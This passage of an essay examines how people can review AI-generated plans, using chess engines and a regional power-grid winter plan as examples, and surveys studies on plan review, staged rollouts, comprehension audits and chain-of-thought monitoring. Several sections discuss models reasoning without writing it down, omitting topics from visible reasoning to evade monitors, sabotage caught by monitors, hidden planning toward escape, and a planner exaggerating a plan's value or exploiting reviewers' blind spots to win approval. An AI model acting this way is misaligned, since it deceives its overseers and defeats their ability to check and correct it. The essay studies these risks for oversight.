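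A plan could also fail after a reviewer had correctly judged it sound. The plan for a trip to Japan got top marks, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only 6% of fully automatic runs succeeded. When people could check each action as the agent carried it out, the success rate rose to about 23%.

Editing helped a little with the money task, where the success rate rose from 0% to between 10% and 13%. But people also damaged plans that had been fine, and the average quality of the plans fell slightly. Overall, people who could both edit the plan and check each action got the right result in 56% of tasks, compared with 54% for people who could do neither, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

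Participants earned an extra £0.05 for each good plan or correct result, so they had little reason to check carefully. Someone responsible for a power grid has much more reason to check a plan carefully, but the plan is also far longer.

Explanations can help with this kind of review. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, people judged plans for problems written in a formal planning language. They were more accurate when the planner explained its plans, but trusted it about as much as before, so measuring trust alone would have missed the benefit.

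Some studies from 2026 looked at how people check an agent's actions or finished work, which should be easier to judge than a plan. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reading a list of the steps an agent had taken on a computer missed small errors with large effects. They found errors faster with a new display.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes on purpose. Participants readily noticed a mistake when it caused an automatic check to fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the mistake but misinterpreted it. A plan that nobody has started has no results to check, so its reviewer doesn't get the warning that a failed check provides.

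People also check an agent's work less as they gain confidence in it, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. About 31% of those surveyed reviewed an agent's changes step by step. One participant felt that watching an agent too closely would defeat the purpose of using it. As a result, a system with a good record will tend to get the least scrutiny, even when it proposes something new.

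### What can stand in for a play-out

An engineer can simulate the same winter with and without a second gas supplier, and simulating 300 winters might take an afternoon. But if there is a 5% chance that the simulator leaves out something that would wreck the plan, the plan's risk of failure stays at 5% or more no matter how many runs succeed.

The risk is greater if the planning system used the simulator to choose among thousands of drafts. The winning draft will tend to benefit from the simulator's errors, just as the best of many training runs benefits from luck. Testing it in a second simulator, built by other people and hidden from the planning system, would catch some of these cases.

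As an alternative that takes fewer resources, Si and colleagues suggest training a model on past research results to predict whether a new idea will work. But Li and Chen point out that published papers leave out failed attempts, so a model trained on them would learn from an unusually successful sample.

A pilot tests part of the plan in the real world. If three towns try the scheme that pays factories to shut down on cold evenings, the reviewer learns whether the factories there shut down. Choosing the towns at random and comparing them with similar towns also gives the reviewer some idea of what would have happened without the scheme.

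Pilots are less informative about rare events. A problem that occurs one winter in five has an 80% chance of not appearing during a one-winter pilot, and adding more towns hardly helps if they all have the same weather. Some problems appear only at full scale. A gas supplier may be able to serve three towns but run short when the whole region needs gas on the same night.

Carrying out a plan in reversible stages restores something like a chess student's freedom to take back a move. How much this helps depends on whether anyone notices a problem in time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the grid plan has a serious flaw, which would do 100 units of harm if the whole plan went ahead but only 10 if it stopped after the first stage. Approving everything at once has an expected harm of 20 units. With stages, the expected harm is 7.4 units if engineers have a 70% chance of spotting the flaw during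 the first stage, and 14.6 if they have only a 30% chance.

Stages also have to be reversible. The operator can cancel a trial payment to factories, but it can't quickly rehire the staff of a closed power station. A system that designs the stages may put such a step early because it saves money. The reviewer should therefore ask what would be lost by stopping after each stage, and who would have the authority to stop.

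Writing down predictions in advance makes it harder to reinterpret the result later, though it doesn't let anyone undo or repeat the plan. Si and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that human and AI ideas would score differently once carried out. When the evidence was mixed, they reported that they couldn't confirm it. In the test Owen and Bye describe, deciding in advance how many training runs would count would have made the extra runs easier to discount.

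Recorded predictions also show what experts misjudge. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators before sharing any results. The median estimate of the chance that a paper would merit at least a weak acceptance was 30%. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts. However, nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, and the agents solved all but one of these problems themselves.

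A plan with 20 dated predictions gives the reviewer 20 results in one winter instead of just one. These are weaker evidence than 20 independent trials, since a mild December could make most of them come true together. The system may also predict only things that are nearly certain, such as higher demand in January than in October. The most useful predictions would probably be wrong if the plan were flawed, and come due while there is still time to stop. For example, the operator can hold back the next stage if there is less gas in storage on 1 December than the minimum the plan predicted.

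### Examining the people who approve

Tests can also check whether the people responsible for AI-written work understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for leading AI companies, where AI already writes most of the code.

Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and study it. They would then question the people responsible, at short notice, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like an oral exam. These people could use AI tools to find and display material, but not to produce their answers. For each important part of the design, code and process, at least one of them would have to explain how it works and why they chose it. Nobody would have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field understands.

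The possible grades are a pass, a conditional pass and a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the team could lose its authority to release anything, and the company could have to withdraw earlier releases. The team could appeal. A bad result would not count against anyone in a performance review, so people would have less reason to hide what they don't know.

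Bodkin and colleagues examined public AI projects from 224 organisations and found some evidence that people are paying less attention to code. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for other changes. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, and public projects may differ from companies' private work.

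If a quarter of all work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, a 99% chance takes 90 audits. This is the same calculation used for track records. Even after 17 passes in a row, the share of work that would fail could still be as high as about 16%.

A reviewer could take the same kind of exam before approving the grid plan. An auditor might ask what happens if the second supplier fails in January, and which later steps depend on its deliveries. Follow-up questions would make this a better test than the recorded talks STOC requires, and preparing for it would make the reviewer read the plan closely. Such an exam would probably have caught many of the people who trusted the plan that put two transactions in one step.

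However, someone can understand a plan without knowing whether it will work. Most of the experts who scored the research ideas in Si and colleagues' study could probably have passed an oral exam on them, but their scores barely predicted the results. An audit would be more useful for plans whose flaws a careful reader can find, and for making sure somebody understands the plan well enough to notice when it starts to go wrong.

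Bodkin and colleagues also discuss how audits could fail. People might cram, auditors who depend on a company for income might be lenient, and competing companies might weaken the rules. They propose giving short notice to discourage cramming, and see external mandates as the strongest protection against the other two problems. Nobody has tried such audits yet, and they suggest starting with a pilot at one company in which a failed audit would not block a release.

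## Whether failure in games implies failure outside them

Anyone who doubts a chess move can play it out, which nobody can do with a winter plan for a power grid. Yet engines still make many moves that people can't explain. This suggests a gloomy argument about AI plans:

1. Board games are the easiest place to explain the decisions of a system that is better than any human.
2. Even there, people can explain only some of the decisions.
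3. So explanations of real plans will be at least as incomplete.

The second premise is true today, though perhaps partly for lack of effort, since few researchers have studied explanation even in chess.

The first premise is more doubtful. Explanations are clearly easier to check in games. But the conclusion follows only if games are at least as easy to explain as plans in every other respect that matters, and there are reasons to think they aren't. Engines don't reason in words, chess positions often have few good moves, and long calculation is unusually useful in chess.

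### Planners that think in words

AlphaZero's reasons for a move are encoded in thousands of activations, which researchers can only partly interpret. Many AI planners, by contrast, write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, in text called a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers from several AI companies, calls this a unique opportunity for safety because people can read the text for signs that a system intends to misbehave. The paper adds that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed and that the opportunity may not last.

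Such notes could help the reviewer of the grid plan find out whether the system considered paying factories to shut down on cold evenings and, if so, why it rejected the idea. An engine's search tree also contains rejected moves, but it lists them with numerical scores rather than reasons.

There is some evidence that reading AI agents' written reasoning helps detect sabotage. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* includes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra monitored agents for sabotage while wrongly flagging 1.5% of innocent cases. It caught 54% of the sabotage when it saw only the agents' actions, and 99% when it could also read their reasoning. This works only if agents write down what they are doing.

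AI systems increasingly don't have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed only problems that would take the student about six minutes.

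The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving a particular topic out of their written reasoning when told to. Doing this over tens of thousands of words is still hard for them, and the tests don't show how often models leave topics out without being told to.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better after their initial training can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to a model's internal design also increase this ability, and later training can make models better at controlling what they write. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought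 monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with text prediction. If the link holds, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because they are aiming for better text prediction.

Language models are quickly getting better at solving chess puzzles without written reasoning. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, GPT-5.5 solved 34% of the puzzles this way, and GPT-6 Astra solved 78%. On these puzzles, a language model can now work much like a chess engine, producing a good move without explaining it.

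In another test, the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question. GPT-6 Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 89%. The numbers contain no reasoning, so the model presumably used the extra text for calculations it never put into words. Even a long written record may therefore leave out important steps.

Overall, the researchers estimate that GPT-6 Astra, without written reasoning, succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person between eight minutes and an hour. The upper end is uncertain because their tests had too few long tasks, so they added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed the model would fail them all. A critic thought it might well succeed at some tasks of two to four hours, and would say only that the true figure is probably above eight minutes.

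Planning a region's electricity supply for a winter takes far longer than an hour, so a system would probably still have to write down much of its work. But a single important decision can take much less time. A commenter on the estimate argued that even four minutes of hidden planning gives a system enough time to consider which harmless-looking actions would help it escape. Another replied that an hour isn't enough to evade good monitors or carry out long-term plans in secret.

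Written reasoning gives reviewers something a chess engine doesn't, at least for now. It is most useful as evidence of what a system considered. But if the notes never mention paying factories, the reviewer can no longer be confident that the idea didn't come up.

### The price of understanding

Suppose a reviewer insists on a plan they can follow. What this costs depends on how much worse the best such plan is:

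price of understanding = value of the best plan − value of the best plan the reviewer can follow

In chess, we can measure this in winning chances. If an engine rates White's knight capture in the opening trap at +1.5 and the best quiet move at +0.5, the Lichess formula converts these ratings into winning chances of 63.5% and 54.6%. A student who plays the quiet move because they can't follow the capture therefore gives up 8.9 percentage points. That is close to the threshold in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020), which counts a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's winning chance by at least ten points.

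However, the 63.5% holds only if the student plays well afterwards. If Black's knight takes White's, the student has to take the bishop and then find the check that regains the lost piece. Suppose a student who misses this ends up a knight down for a pawn, at −2, with a winning chance of 32.4%. Without further help from the engine, the capture is then better than the quiet move only if the student is at least 71% likely to find the follow-up. For a weaker student, the quiet move is better as well as easier to understand.

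Playing only moves the student understands can reduce the chance of winning by much more. If White's king is under attack, one obscure move may keep White's winning chance at 50%, while every move the student understands leaves it at 10%, a loss of 40 percentage points.

A position with only one good move isn't always difficult, though. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that their models predicted people's moves more accurately when the gap in winning chances between the best and second-best moves was larger. In many of these positions the only good move is obvious, such as recapturing a piece. Playing only moves that people can understand greatly reduces the chance of winning only when good moves are both scarce and hard to understand.

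### Is reality as unforgiving as chess?

Real problems may offer many more good options than a chess position does. If ten plans for the grid would work about equally well, the reviewer can reject nine that are hard to follow and lose almost nothing.

In the argument over the second Deception Chess game, someone responded to the point that most legal chess moves are terrible by saying that the same is true of reality. This may well be right, but reality can still offer more good options than chess because it offers more options overall. If only one in a thousand of a million possible grid plans is good, there are still a thousand good plans, compared with three good moves for a chess player if three of 35 are good.

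A better objection is that those thousand plans may be nearly the same. Small changes usually matter less in the real world than in chess, where moving one pawn instead of its neighbour can lose the game. Paying 410 factories instead of 400 makes little difference over a winter. The reviewer then has many plans of almost equal value, but if the original is incomprehensible, so are its variants. The reviewer needs a good plan of a different kind, and how often one exists is an open question. One probably exists for much of the routine running of a power grid, but may not in an emergency such as a regional blackout, when the operator has to restart power stations in a particular order and has little time.

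It is also harder to measure outside chess how much is lost by choosing a plan people understand over the best one. A chess engine can evaluate the best move and the student's preferred move within seconds. For the grid, the estimate usually comes from the system that wrote the plans, which could exaggerate the obscure plan's advantage to get it approved.

Suppose the obscure plan is expected to save 50 million and the clear one 47 million, and that a hidden flaw in either would cost 100 million. The clear plan is then the better choice if the obscure one is more than three percentage points more likely to contain such a flaw. The experiments on plan review suggest that few reviewers could rule out a difference that large.

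### Engines that allow for weaker players

A system meant to offer understandable options needs some model of what people understand. Chess researchers have begun by predicting which moves people play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe Maia, a set of nine neural networks, each trained on 12 million online games between players of similar strength. Maia predicted up to 53% of human moves, compared with 46% for Leela and 41% for Stockfish.

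Limiting how far Stockfish could search didn't make it play more like a weak human. The strongest of the Stockfish versions tested was generally the best at predicting people's moves, even those of fairly weak players. By analogy, a less capable planner might just give the reviewer worse plans that are no easier to follow.

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built chess engines to work with weaker partners. In one of their games, each side has a strong player and a weak one. A coin toss before every move decides which of them plays it, and they can't consult each other. The weak players were copies of Maia that imitated roughly the bottom fifth of Lichess players.

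One of the new engines, EXP, looks two half-moves ahead and allows for the chance that a weak player will make the next move. Playing alone against Leela, it scored 14%. With a weak partner, it scored 66.5% against Leela paired with an identical partner. EXP's own moves gave up an average of 0.21 percentage points more winning chance than Leela's, but its partner's moves gave up 0.84 points less than those of Leela's partner, which more than made up the difference.

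Strong human players do something similar. In a variant where one player names a type of piece and a partner chooses the move, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said he often picks a weaker option that suits his partner better.

Hamade and colleagues call a move interpretable if a weaker player can find an effective way to continue after it. This definition is useful because researchers can apply it without asking anyone for an explanation. But a reviewer needs more than this, because a player can continue well from a position without knowing why the last move was good. Likewise, a night shift can carry out a plan without knowing whether anyone should have approved it.

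EXP also did well partly because it set traps for the weak player on the other team. It used the same model of weak players' mistakes to help its own weak teammate and exploit the opposing one. An AI system that predicts exactly which plans a reviewer can follow can probably also predict fairly well which flaws the reviewer will miss.

The engines' success also depended on their partners' style. When the researchers replaced Maia with a Stockfish version weakened to the same level, engines trained to work with Maia lost. No people played in the experiments, but EXP was also tested with imitations of 23 individual human players. It did better with these, although it expected only a generic Maia. It scored above 50% with at least 18 of them, but the median was only 53.3%.

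Later models can imitate players more closely. *Chessformer* (2026) describes how researchers moved from Maia's separate networks to a single model that adapts to a player's strength, and then to models of individual players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combines a human-like model with the engine Stockfish. The model proposes 16 moves that a person might play, Stockfish evaluates only those, and a small network uses the results to improve the prediction. The 16 moves included the one the player chose in 99.9% of decisions by players rated 2500 to 2800 and 99.7% of decisions by players rated above 3000.

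Carlson aims to predict human moves, but the same arrangement could give advice. A model of the reviewer would propose options the reviewer might have thought of, and a much stronger system would choose among them. Limiting the choice to these options would lose whatever the best option outside the list would have added. In chess, a list of 16 moves includes nearly half of the 35 or so that are legal, so it doesn't exclude much, whereas a list of 16 grid plans would exclude almost everything. People also play moves they don't understand, so the list might still contain plans that the reviewer can't judge.

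### Long calculation in a noisy world

Some chess moves are good for reasons that only a huge calculation can establish. If plans that depend on such calculations rarely help in the real world, reviewers lose little by rejecting them. Barak and Edelman argue roughly this in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, though their main subject is whether people will lose control of AI.

Barak and Edelman compare two ways for a company to use AI. An "AI advisor" recommends decisions and explains how each would improve something people can measure. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An "AI CEO" follows a long strategy with no short justification, and the company has to trust it until the benefits arrive. They liken this to an engine that sacrifices its queen because it has an answer to every reply, to every reply after that, and so on. They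 expect AI advisors to be useful but see little evidence for the benefits of an AI CEO, because they think the world is too unpredictable for such elaborate strategies.

More skill might not help much with long forecasts, such as those of the weather. If errors double every two days, halving the initial error keeps a forecast useful for only two more days, and making it a thousand times smaller adds only about 20 days.

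Plans face a similar problem. Suppose one plan is worth 100 if all 20 of its predictions are right and nothing otherwise, while a simpler plan is worth 50 if all five of its predictions are right. If errors are independent, the average values are:

| Accuracy of each prediction | Long plan | Short plan |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.2 | 29.5 |
| 95% | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| 99% | 81.8 | 47.5 |

The reviewer loses nothing by choosing the short plan at 95% accuracy, but loses more than 34 at 99%. The argument therefore depends on how predictable the problem is to the AI system, and more problems may be predictable to a better system.

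Barak and Edelman also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. They argue that if leading a company depended mainly on processing information quickly, its leaders should come from the top 0.1%. This is fairly weak evidence. Heads of the smallest companies in the data had scored only 0.4 above average, so processing information quickly may well help. And we can't infer much from differences between people about a system that processes information far faster than any of them.

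The essay is also old enough to mention GPT-3 as a recent success. It says that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used for AlphaZero, had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. Taylor and colleagues now describe AI agents that carry out long tasks with growing autonomy.

A reader of the essay objected that an AI system needs only one long strategy that works, so it isn't enough to show that such strategies usually fail. The objection is serious if the system is hostile and can choose where to try. It matters less to a reviewer choosing among honest proposals, who mostly wants to know how much is lost, on average, by rejecting one.

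The best reply, I'd say, would be that a planner doesn't have to predict the whole winter to benefit from superior skill.

An AI system that can't predict far ahead can still react quickly and well to each surprise. Chess engines do this too, recalculating after every move instead of sticking to the main line. A system that can't predict January's demand can still arrange reserves in November and adjust them every hour. Noise therefore weakens the case for long plans but not for relying on AI. It also makes review harder, because the reviewer faces thousands of small decisions instead of one plan and can at best approve the rules the system must follow.

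Noise can also make a plan harder to check. A mathematical proof contains no noise, so very long calculation can be useful, but a computer can check the result. In a very noisy setting, nobody can check a long plan in advance, but such plans are seldom useful anyway. The difficult cases lie in between, where a system can calculate far ahead but people have no easy way to test the plan. For example, a system might coordinate the safety switches at a thousand substations so that they work together in a rare kind of storm. The physics may be predictable enough to make this worthwhile, but a full test would require such a storm.

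### From success in games to success outside

Four grandmasters improved after studying AlphaZero's concepts. The hopeful conclusion that people can also learn to understand superhuman plans follows only if plans are no harder than games in the respects that made the lessons work, such as having a trusted engine to check the answers against.

Even within chess, people's success in working with engines doesn't guarantee success with later engines. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and engines consistently beat engines alone in tournaments of the 1990s and 2000s. But Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything.

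Failure in games implies failure on real-world plans only if games are at least as easy for the method being tested, and success in games implies success on plans only if games are at least as hard. Neither condition holds for every method, but either can hold for a particular one. For example, copies of KataGo miss each other's mistakes despite unlimited practice games, so there is little reason to expect copies of a planning system to do better without such practice.

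Success is more likely to carry over outside games if researchers first remove the game's advantages. If beginners could reliably win at Deception Chess without play-outs, that would be much better evidence for reviewers than the grandmasters' scores. Even then, the beginners would still have the advantage of a clear goal, checkmate.
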